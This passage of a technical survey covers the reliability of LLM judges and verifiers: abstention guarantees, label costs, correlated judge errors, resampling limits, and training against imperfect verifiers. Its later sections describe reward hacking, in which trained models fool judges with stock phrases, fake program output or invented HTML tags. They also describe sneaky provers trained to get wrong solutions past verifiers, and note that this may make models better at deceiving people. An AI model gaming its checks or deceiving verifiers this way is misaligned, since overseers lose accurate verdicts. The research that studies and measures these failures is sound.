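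*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a similar method for factual questions, where the judge must decide whether an answer is correct. If the judge is uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, then abstains if still uncertain. The table shows how many verdicts remained after abstentions when Qwen3-14B judged a smaller model's answers. Each row is a standard set of questions.

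| Questions | Target error 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21% accepted | 78% | 98% | 100% |
| PopQA | 19% accepted | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 2% accepted | 26% | 64% | 86% |
| NQ-Open | 0% accepted | 5% | 56% | 81% |

Average error among accepted verdicts was at or below the target in every configuration tested, but a strict target can leave almost no accepted verdicts. A better answering model also made the judge's task harder. On TriviaQA with a 10% target, the share of verdicts accepted fell from 78% to 46% when Llama-3.1-70B wrote the answers.

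Some abstention is unavoidable when a judge's error rate exceeds the target. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the minimum abstention rate as (μ − α)/(1 − α), where μ is the judge's error rate without abstention and α is the target error rate among the verdicts it keeps. For μ = 24% and α = 10%, the minimum is 15.6%. Even if the judge dropped only wrong verdicts, it would have to drop 16 of the 24 errors in every hundred verdicts, leaving 8 errors among 84. On NQ-Open, Qwen3-14B was wrong 23% of the time without abstention, so it could in principle have met the 10% target by dropping about 14% of its verdicts, but it dropped 95%. Most of the excess comes from a confidence score that doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones well enough, and some comes from the margin for a small sample.

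Badshah and colleagues also prove the bound only for a single pair of thresholds fixed in advance, one for the first attempt and one for the attempt after the search, but in practice they try many pairs and keep the one that accepts the most verdicts. Some pairs will look good by luck, and this selection favours them. They also report a stricter version that divides δ by the number of pairs. With a thousand values for each threshold, and so a million pairs, a pair with no observed errors needs more than five times as many accepted cases to pass. An evaluator could instead choose the thresholds on half of the labels and compute the bound on the other half.

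Badshah and colleagues took the trusted labels in their main experiments from another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with a reference. The bound therefore limits disagreement with that model's grading. When they instead labelled answers by exact match with the reference, the share of NQ-Open verdicts accepted at a 15% target fell from 56% to zero, mainly because exact matching marks correct answers as wrong if they are worded differently. The mathematics is equally valid for both sets of labels, so it can't be used to decide which set to trust.

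### When confidence is a poor guide

Jung and colleagues assume that the rate of disagreement tends to rise as the threshold falls. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) object that this is often untrue, because verdicts with higher confidence did not always agree with people more often in their tests. They repeated the method with newer judges, a target of 85% agreement and δ = 10%, so about 90% of runs should have met the target. On HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, only 46.9% of runs met it with one sequence of judges and 37.0% with another. Jin and colleagues trained a small network to produce a better confidence score, which raised these figures to 51.6% and 42.8%, still far below 90%.

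The problem can be worse when the judge chooses among many answers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) compares every pair of confidence thresholds and calculates the fraction of pairs in which the stricter threshold gives lower agreement. This fraction is 0 for a perfect order and about 0.5 for a random one. When Qwen2.5-72B judged summaries, the fraction rose from 0.14 to 0.34 as the number of candidate answers grew.

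The guarantee itself may not depend on this assumption. Suppose the evaluator lists the thresholds in advance and some are bad, meaning that their true disagreement is above the target. The method tests them in order and stops at the first failure, so it can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad one passed its test. The chance of that is at most δ, whatever the order. A poorly ordered confidence score should therefore reduce the number of accepted verdicts, since one early failure ends the search, but it shouldn't invalidate the guarantee.

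That leaves the low success rates unexplained. Jin and colleagues measured success on finite test sets, where a sound threshold can miss the target by chance. Runs in which no threshold passed could also have lowered the figure, if the paper counted them as failures. Neither possibility is a good reason to ignore a result of 37%. Anyone planning to rely on this method should first test it on their own labelled data and count how often the guarantee holds.

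### Limiting the effect of a known bias

An evaluator can also limit how much a particular bias affects a verdict. Position bias is the easiest case. If the judge compares two answers in both orders and the evaluator averages the results, swapping the answers can't change the outcome. This holds for every pair and needs no labels.

Formatting and length have no such simple remedy, but one can measure their effect by changing the format of some answers without changing their content. Suppose this never moves a score by more than half a point on a ten-point scale. The evaluator can then add random noise to every score, an idea borrowed from differential privacy, which uses noise to hide any one person's effect on published statistics. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a shift of Δ in the score changes the chance of passing by at most

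2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For Δ = 0.5 and σ = 2, the chance changes by at most about 10 percentage points, wherever the pass mark is.

This bounds the effect of formatting on the verdict, but not how often the verdict is wrong. A judge that gives every answer a 7 is unaffected by formatting but useless. The noise also hides real differences, so an answer that deserves half a point more gains at most the same 10 percentage points in its chance of passing. The bound covers only biases that someone has thought to measure, and only shifts up to the size of those in the sample, so it doesn't cover an answer whose formatting moves the score by three points.

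### How many labels a guarantee needs

Developers use judges largely to avoid paying for expert labels. But Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed for a given precision by more than about half. This result applies to estimates of a model's accuracy from right-or-wrong grades.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90 times out of 100. With unlimited judge verdicts, prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a fraction ρ², the square of the correlation between verdict and truth. In the most favourable case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and, by mistake, 10 right ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, so an evaluation that would have needed 1,000 labels still needs about 560. If the judge instead passes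 everything, it is still right 90 times out of 100, but the correlation is zero and it saves no labels. As the model gets closer to perfect and the judge's accuracy rises with it, the largest possible saving approaches half the labels but never exceeds it.

This matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge. A judge can save far more when it is much more accurate than the model, for example when it compares final answers with an answer key.

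Showing that a judge's error rate is very low takes many labels, even if the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose an expert checks n randomly chosen accepted verdicts and finds them all correct. If the true error rate were r, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives an upper bound of about 3/n at 95% confidence. The exact binomial formula in the selective methods gives the same result when there are no errors.

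| Accepted verdicts checked, no errors found | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

One error among the n raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If an expert needed ten minutes for each proof, checking three million would take 500,000 hours, or more than 250 years of full-time work. The labels would also have to be almost perfect, because experts who wrongly approve one proof in a thousand can't show that a judge errs less than once in a million, however many proofs they read.

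Forty rounds of Freivalds' check take almost no effort and limit the chance of accepting a wrong matrix product to about one in 1.1 trillion. To match that bound for a judge by checking its verdicts, experts would need more than three trillion labels. Freivalds' check takes far less work because a mathematical argument covers every possible wrong product, while the labels are the only evidence about the judge.

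### When the new answers are different

A calibration set can stop being representative when users ask new kinds of question or a developer updates the answering model. Badshah and colleagues say that any change of task, answering model or judge calls for a new calibration. Small changes may do little harm. When Badshah's team repeated their web searches three months later, fewer than half of the top three pages were the same, but the average error stayed within the target. Jung and colleagues calibrated on the answers of some chatbots and tested on those of others, and their method still reached its target more than 90% of the time. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how large a change would make a given judge's calibration unreliable.

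Adaptation is a more serious problem. Suppose experts have checked 3,000 accepted verdicts without finding an error, so the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1%. That bound is correct for the population the experts sampled, but a prover who finds one wrong answer that the judge accepts can submit it every time. The soundness error is therefore still 1, and no number of labels from the old population will lower it. Using the judge to select the best of many answers also changes the population, even if nobody intends to exploit the judge's errors.

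An evaluator can get a bound that holds against any prover by sampling answers only after the prover has committed to them. The prover submits a fixed batch of answers, the judge grades them, and the evaluator then draws a random sample of the accepted answers for experts to check. If more than 1% of the accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 300 will expose at least one error with a probability of about 95%, however the prover chose the answers. This probability comes from the evaluator's random choice, as in Freivalds' check, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume exchangeability. The bound covers only that batch and allows up to 1% of the accepted answers to be wrong. If the prover cares about only one wrong answer, the sample will probably miss it.

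## What repetition, selection and training do to the error rate

A judge's measured error rate describes single verdicts on answers from one source. But developers often ask the judge several times, generate answers until it accepts one, or train a model on its verdicts. All three change how often an accepted answer is wrong, so a judge that did well in testing can do badly in use.

### Asking the same judge again

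Suppose a judge reads 1,000 wrong answers. It accepts 50 of them on every run, accepts each of another 200 on 30% of runs, and never accepts the other 750. A single run accepts about 110 on average. A majority vote lowers this to about 93 with three runs, 70 with nine, and 50 with a hundred or so. More runs can't lower the false positive rate below 5%, because the judge accepts the same 50 answers every time. In contrast, each new round of Freivalds' check has an independent chance of catching any wrong product.

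Voting can also make a judge less accurate. If the judge accepted each of the 200 answers on 70% of runs, a single run would accept about 190 wrong answers and a majority of nine runs about 230, because the majority would usually be wrong about the 200. Requiring all nine runs to accept an answer would eliminate most of the 200, but it would also reject more correct answers, and the 50 would still pass.

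Repetition is still worthwhile when a judge's verdicts vary a lot from run to run. Kwok and colleagues found that repeated evaluation, finer scores and separate criteria made their verifier better at picking the best of several attempts at long tasks. But a developer can't tell from the votes alone how much error remains, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict on every run.

### Panels of judges

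A panel of different models would avoid this problem if the models made different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

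If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here. Even a hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

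All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The judges all agreed on a label for 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had been independent and equally accurate, about 0.02% of their unanimous labels would have been wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, and the most closely correlated pair was Claude and Gemini.

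Some of these pairs are ambiguous, so the most common human label isn't always the right answer. But ambiguity explains only part of the result, because the panel was still equivalent to only about 2.7 independent judges on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

Across four sets of questions, the panel scored between 6.5 points below and 0.2 points above its best member, but identifying the best member requires labelled data. On the main set, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, while its members averaged about 67.5%, so a panel can be a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which judge to trust.

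Other measurements also show shared errors, though their size varies:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. According to Kohli, it covered more than 350 models and found a rate of 60% on some benchmarks. The correlation was higher for more accurate models and for models from the same developer.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the style of the prompt or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.
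- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

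The link with accuracy is worrying, because it suggests that better models may make fewer mistakes but share more of them.

Whether extra votes help depends on the task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses eight judges' verdicts on answers by Llama-3.1-70B to compare a single call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority vote of nine such calls. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the judges often made the same mistake, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. Voting raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and the share of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. The increase was proportionally larger for wrong answers, so the accepted answers became slightly less reliable. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct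 ones by 7%.

A user should measure the error rate of the panel as a whole on labelled answers, because multiplying the members' separate error rates can greatly understate the risk.

### Why resampling stops helping

Developers often have a model attempt a problem repeatedly until the verifier accepts an answer. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, s the verifier's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability ps, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is therefore

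ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

If a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers (s = 0.95) and 5% of incorrect ones (f = 0.05), an accepted answer has about a 68% chance of being correct on a problem that the model solves one time in ten. The chance falls to about 16% on a problem that it solves one time in a hundred.

Further attempts don't change this figure, because after each rejection the process starts again with the same chance of ending on a wrong answer. If the verifier accepts an attempt with probability A (the denominator of the formula), the process returns a correct answer on the first attempt with probability ps, on the second with probability (1 − A)ps, on the third with probability (1 − A)²ps, and so on. These probabilities sum to ps/A, the same formula as before.

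The table shows the harder problem, with p = 0.01. The last column assumes a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 5% of correct ones.

| Maximum attempts | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns a correct answer if f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 38.2% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 16.1% | 83.7% | 61.5% |
| 1,000 | 16.1% | 83.9% | 99.99% |

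More attempts make the process more likely to return an answer, but with the imperfect verifier there are always about five wrong answers for each correct one. With few attempts, the two verifiers give similar results, so a small test may not reveal this limit.

When the verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct are multiplied by s/f, which is 19 here, so odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, a probability of 16%. A second judge with the same error rates and independent errors would multiply the odds by 19 again, making an answer that both accept 78% likely to be correct. If the second judge instead accepts 60% of the wrong answers that the first accepted, and still 95% of the correct ones, the probability rises only from 16% to 23%. To reach 90% with a single judge, the developer would need a false positive rate of about one in a thousand.

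### Experiments on resampling

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) demonstrated this limit on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which accepted programs were correct. One false positive was a program that should have returned the positive numbers in a list but also converted them to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers.

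Each model generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. The weaker the model, the larger the share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. Many of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts, because their programs that passed the tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

Programs accepted on later attempts are less likely to be correct, because the easy tasks are soon finished and mostly hard ones remain. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy and Llama solves them on 87% of attempts, while the other 42% are hard and Llama solves them on 13% of attempts. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These numbers imply that a program accepted on the first attempt has an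 84% chance of being correct. After two rejections, there is a 97% chance that the task is hard, and a program accepted on the third attempt has a 42% chance of being correct.

If bugs do serious harm, the developer should therefore stop early, even if attempts are free. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. If the harm is greater, it can be best not to use the model at all.

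The larger set of tests may itself be too strict. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that in a later study of MBPP, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), only about half of the apparent false positives were wrong on inspection. The exact rates for MBPP are therefore uncertain, but the limit exists whenever f is above zero.

Iyengar confirmed that the false positive rate depends on the generator. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of wrong programs by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models have more wrong programs among those accepted, because Iyengar divides by all wrong programs and the other study divides by all accepted programs. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, then among 1,000 attempts by each, the tests accept about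 14 wrong programs and 100 correct ones from the weak model, and about 47 wrong programs and 850 correct ones from the strong model. Wrong programs are then about 12% of those accepted from the weak model but only 5% from the strong one, because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes, even though the tests catch a smaller share of them.

Reward models give scores, so a developer can adjust for the strength of the model being checked by changing the pass mark. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from a stronger Llama model than from a weaker one. When Iyengar reset the pass mark so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the stronger model.

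Another common method is to generate a fixed number of answers and return the one with the highest score. The error rate then depends on how often top-scoring answers are correct, which may be better or worse than the average for accepted answers. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a group of verifiers gave a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, choosing the highest score did worse, at about 43% compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge.

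A verifier can also lower the success rate when there is only one attempt per task. Iyengar studied a programming agent that solved 32.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with single attempts. Discarding the attempts that a model-based verifier scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because some of them were correct and there was no second attempt to replace them. This could still be worthwhile for a developer who would rather have no program than a wrong one.

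### Training against a verifier

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a problem, a verifier scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Training goes further than selection because the model learns to produce the kind of answer the verifier accepts.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum:

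score = true quality + bias + random noise.

Asking the judge repeatedly and averaging its scores reduces the noise but not the bias. Training also averages out much of the noise over many problems. The score can rise during training because the answers improve or because they acquire features that the judge overrates. A model can often learn a stock opening phrase much more easily than mathematics, so the score can rise faster than correctness, or keep rising while correctness falls, which researchers call reward hacking.

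Random errors do less damage in training than in selection. With the same verifier as before, a correct answer receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.95 and a wrong one with probability 0.05. On a problem with p = 0.01, most rewarded answers are wrong. But each correct answer is 19 times as likely to be rewarded as each wrong one, so training still favours correct answers.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) mathematically analyses training with a verifier that makes random errors. Whether the model improves depends on J = s − f, where s is the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers and f is the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The model improves if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. When J is positive, noise mainly slows learning.

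This analysis no longer holds if the model can learn to cause the errors. Suppose the 5% of wrong answers that pass all use the same trick, and the trick always works. It earns a reward of 1, while a correct answer earns 0.95 on average. J starts at 0.90, but as the model learns the trick, f approaches 1 and J falls to about −0.05. The measured 5% was accurate for the model before training, but training changed the answers the verifier had to judge.

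In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can always check. They added errors to a perfect verifier and trained small models against it. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. The effect was similar when the verifier rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

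A verifier that accepted any answer containing a chosen word did far more harm, and how much depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". A model can write "Certainly" and then do the sum properly. With "python", the model learned to write what looked like a program and make up its output, giving −33.054 for the sum above instead of 79.637. The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes, and accuracy could collapse even when that rate was very low.

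Real judges can fail in the same way. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems with a small language model as the judge. The judge saw both the right answer and the model's reasoning. Even so, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early, because the model had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. In another case that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept.

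A panel of judges doesn't necessarily prevent this, since its members share errors. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), the judges on a panel shared a mild doubt, and training on their verdicts turned it into a fixed habit of refusing to answer in the model.

### How much noise training tolerates

Training can succeed with a surprisingly poor verifier. Gupta and Joshi collect these results from experiments that added random errors to the rewards:

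| Errors in the reward | Model or task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed for 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without errors |
| Reversed for 50% of questions (J = 0) | Same experiment | No learning |
| Reversed for 30% of questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Collapse |
| Reversed for up to 15% of groups of answers | Programming | Within 2 points of training without errors |
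| Reversed for 10% of individual answers | Programming | Loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points |

The Llama result doesn't fit the simple theory, which predicts only slower learning when J is 0.4. Limits on training time and penalties that keep a model close to its starting point can also turn a delay into a lasting loss. A positive J is therefore encouraging but doesn't guarantee a good result.

Naturally occurring errors can be harmless too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained models on programming tasks whose tests accepted some wrong programs. These false positives raised the training score by about 8 points, but accuracy on separate tasks changed by only 0.2 points. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 training steps, so the models didn't learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

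Developers can sometimes correct for random errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, estimate how often a verifier rejects correct answers by sending some rejected answers to a second verifier, then adjust training accordingly. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real verifiers, this correction improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary rule-based reward. They also note that nobody has tested such corrections against errors that a model can learn to exploit.

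Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which model-based judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the trained model worse than it was before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. These figures are a useful rough guide but not a safe threshold, because even a very low starting error rate may not be safe when the model can learn to cause the errors.

An improvement after training with a noisy verifier is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the verifier, unless the study also includes tests with random rewards and with problems newer than the model. In one experiment, random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the model may have already seen the problems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

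A developer can detect much of this exploitation by having experts or a more reliable verifier check samples throughout training. If the judge's scores rise while the scores from these checks stay flat, the model is probably exploiting an error in the judge, and the developer should stop training or replace the judge.

### Searching against a proof checker

A sound proof checker has f = 0, so the formula gives 1 for every p above zero. If a model proves a theorem only once in a million attempts, the developer can run it millions of times and rely on any proof the checker accepts. If the checker rejects some valid proofs, the model only needs more attempts. Training on the checker's verdicts makes the model better at finding proofs that pass, all of which are valid.

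This holds only if the search doesn't find a bug in the checker. For a false conjecture, p is 0, so the formula gives 0 for any f above zero. Every accepted "proof" of that conjecture would be an exploit. A bug that ordinary proofs never trigger therefore matters more when a model makes billions of attempts, or when training rewards it for each accepted proof. AI systems have already found such bugs when people asked them to look, so a developer who trains against a checker has good reason to recheck accepted proofs with independent checkers.

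Search can also exploit errors in the translation into formal language. Gupta and Joshi describe a way to train models without an answer key, by taking the most common answer to each problem and checking it with a Lean proof. For three models, the results matched those of training with the correct answers; one pair of averages was 35.40 and 35.56. But only 84.5% of the answers that passed the translation and proof steps were correct, because a wrong answer can still earn a reward if the proof is valid but the statement was mistranslated.

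## Interactive proofs with a language model as verifier

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a strong prover. Researchers have tried to use this structure to give model-based verifiers some of the protection against dishonest provers that proof checkers have. The structure alone provides no guarantee, because the classical theorems assume that the verifier checks correctly, and a language model may not.

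### Training a verifier against a deceptive prover

In a prover–verifier game, a verifier learns to judge solutions while a prover learns to convince it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a small verifier and a larger prover on school mathematics problems with known answers. A prompt gives the prover one of two roles. The helpful prover earns its reward for solutions that are correct and convincing, and the sneaky prover for solutions that are wrong and convincing. Each round has two phases:

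1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains in both roles against this verifier, and some of its new solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

Kirchner and colleagues also analysed an idealised version of the game, in which the verifier gives each solution a score from 0 to 1 and loses points whenever a correct solution gets less than 1 or a wrong one gets more than 0. The verifier fixes its scores first, and the provers then respond as well as they can. They proved that the players are at an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy, exactly when completeness and soundness hold. Soundness follows because, if the verifier gave some wrong solution a score above 0, the sneaky prover would find and submit that solution, and the verifier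 would lose points. The verifier could have avoided any loss by scoring every solution correctly, so it would not have chosen those scores.

The theorem assumes a prover that can find any solution and a verifier that can score every solution correctly. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models don't meet these assumptions and that training may never reach an equilibrium. They therefore have only experimental evidence that the verifiers they trained are sound.

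Kirchner and colleagues attacked the trained verifiers with new sneaky provers, using three different rewards, and the results were encouraging. After the initial round, none of the attacks fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three still worked against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. The researchers call these tests far from complete and know of no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover.

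Human contractors also judged the solutions, with 45 seconds for each. Over the rounds, they became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's, although the second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The method may therefore also produce a model that is better at deceiving people.

### The cost of making answers checkable

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It solved more problems, but it began to solve each one in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. The helpful prover from the game stayed as easy to check as the original model but was less accurate. Kim and Lee report that it got 60% of answers right, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

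In February 2026 Kim and Lee proposed splitting the work between two models. The solver is trained only to give correct answers, and the translator rewrites its solution in a form the verifier can check. A faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky translator argues for a wrong one. The sneaky translator sees the correct answer, so it knows which answer to avoid without solving the problem. Kim and Lee prove a similar equilibrium theorem, which also assumes that a perfect verifier is available.

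Their solver started from Llama-2-7b-chat, an older open model that solved 9.6% of 1,024 test problems. Training for correctness raised this to 57.0%, and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. An ordinary prover–verifier game reached 22.3%. That comparison may exaggerate the benefit of splitting the work, because the prover in the ordinary game had no separate space to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee suggest that this lack could be another main cause of the tax.

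The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, so it also wrote up the solver's wrong answers, which were 43% of the total. Users depend on the verifier to reject those. Kim and Lee noticed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but did not test whether people found them easier to check. Their experiment is good evidence that accuracy need not fall, but much weaker evidence that the answers became easier to check.

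### Questioning an answer before accepting it

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc and colleagues, May 2026) uses existing models without further training. A prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. A verifier, usually a smaller model, then accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. The exchange can last up to 12 turns. The protocol marks an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

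The table shows results for the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond and 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The last two columns give the verifier's sensitivity and false positive rate on the prover's first answers.

| Questions | Prover / verifier | "Reliable" answers that were right | Other answers that were right | Right first answers accepted | Wrong first answers accepted |
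|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 66.9% | 14.9% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 54.2% | 4.4% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% | 3 of 8 |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 25.0% | 32.1% |
| HLE | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 73.5% | 36.9% |

On GPQA, the verdicts of the Claude and GPT verifiers separate good answers from bad ones fairly well. The answers the Gemini verifier approved were 97.3% accurate, which is comparable to the other two, but the answers it did not approve were nearly as accurate. On HLE, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. The difference may be due to chance, but Sedoc and colleagues plausibly suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess at all.

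The first row comes from the later paper by Zhang and colleagues, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. For the same pair, *Trust but Verify* reports that 84.2% of the reliable answers were right, compared with 52.2% of the others. Both papers report a large gap, but its size is uncertain.

Sedoc and colleagues also tried a simpler method, asking Sonnet each question eight times and trusting it only when all eight answers agreed. Those answers were right 91.5% of the time, better than the 84.2%, but covered 72% of the questions, compared with 77% for the dialogue. The dialogue's clearest advantage was that it needed only about three model calls per question. The two methods make different mistakes, and when both approved an answer, it was right 96.3% of the time.

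Sedoc and colleagues do not claim formal soundness, and they assume an honest prover, one that defends the answer it thinks is best. Zhang and colleagues dropped that assumption by telling Sonnet the correct answer and instructing it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, and 9.1% when the instructions also told Sonnet that its opponent was a smaller model, though the difference could be due to chance. Both rates are below the 14.9% in the table, probably because an honest prover is mostly wrong on hard questions, while the deceptive one also had to defend wrong answers to easy questions. These are only observed rates for two sets of instructions.

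### What soundness would require

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) states conditions under which such questioning would be sound. The verifier is a person who runs a series of checks. Let q be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check that the verifier carries out correctly, and c a lower limit on the chance that the verifier does carry it out correctly. Both limits must hold in every round, after any conversation and whatever the prover says. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most

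q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The verifier starts with an evidence score of 1, divides it by q̄ after every passed check, and rejects the claim if any check fails. It accepts once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. For example, q is 1/2 for Freivalds' check with coins. If the verifier does the arithmetic correctly 99% of the time, q̄ is 0.505, and five passes raise the score to about 30, which is above the 20 required for δ = 5%.

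Zhang and colleagues prove that no prover can get a false claim accepted with probability above δ. In each round, the score of a false claim is divided by q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise drops to 0, so its average never exceeds 1. For example, a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20.

The proof depends on the verifier catching a bad step often enough, whatever the prover says. Suppose a language model runs the checks by its own judgement, and some reply always gets a false claim past it. Then q̄ is 1, and dividing by 1 leaves the score unchanged however many checks the claim passes. Haiku rejected more than 90% of deceptive defences, but that doesn't rule out such a reply. Zhang and colleagues accept a model-based checker in their protocol only if someone can bound its chance of passing a false claim for every prover.

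A language model can still help choose the questions. Suppose the verifier makes an exact random check with probability λ in each round, and that check catches a false claim with probability at least ρ. Then the probability q that a false claim survives a round is at most 1 − λρ, even if all the model's questions are useless. The model's questions may find errors sooner, but the guarantee comes entirely from the exact checks.

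If each check is unlikely to find the error, the protocol becomes impractical. Suppose a schedule has 100 requirements, and each round the organiser checks one at random, correctly 90% of the time. Reaching δ = 5% takes 332 passed checks. A correct schedule must pass all of them, and the theorem's lower bound on the chance of that is close to zero, because any mistake by the organiser could cause a rejection. Checking the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and catch a conflict with probability at least 99%.

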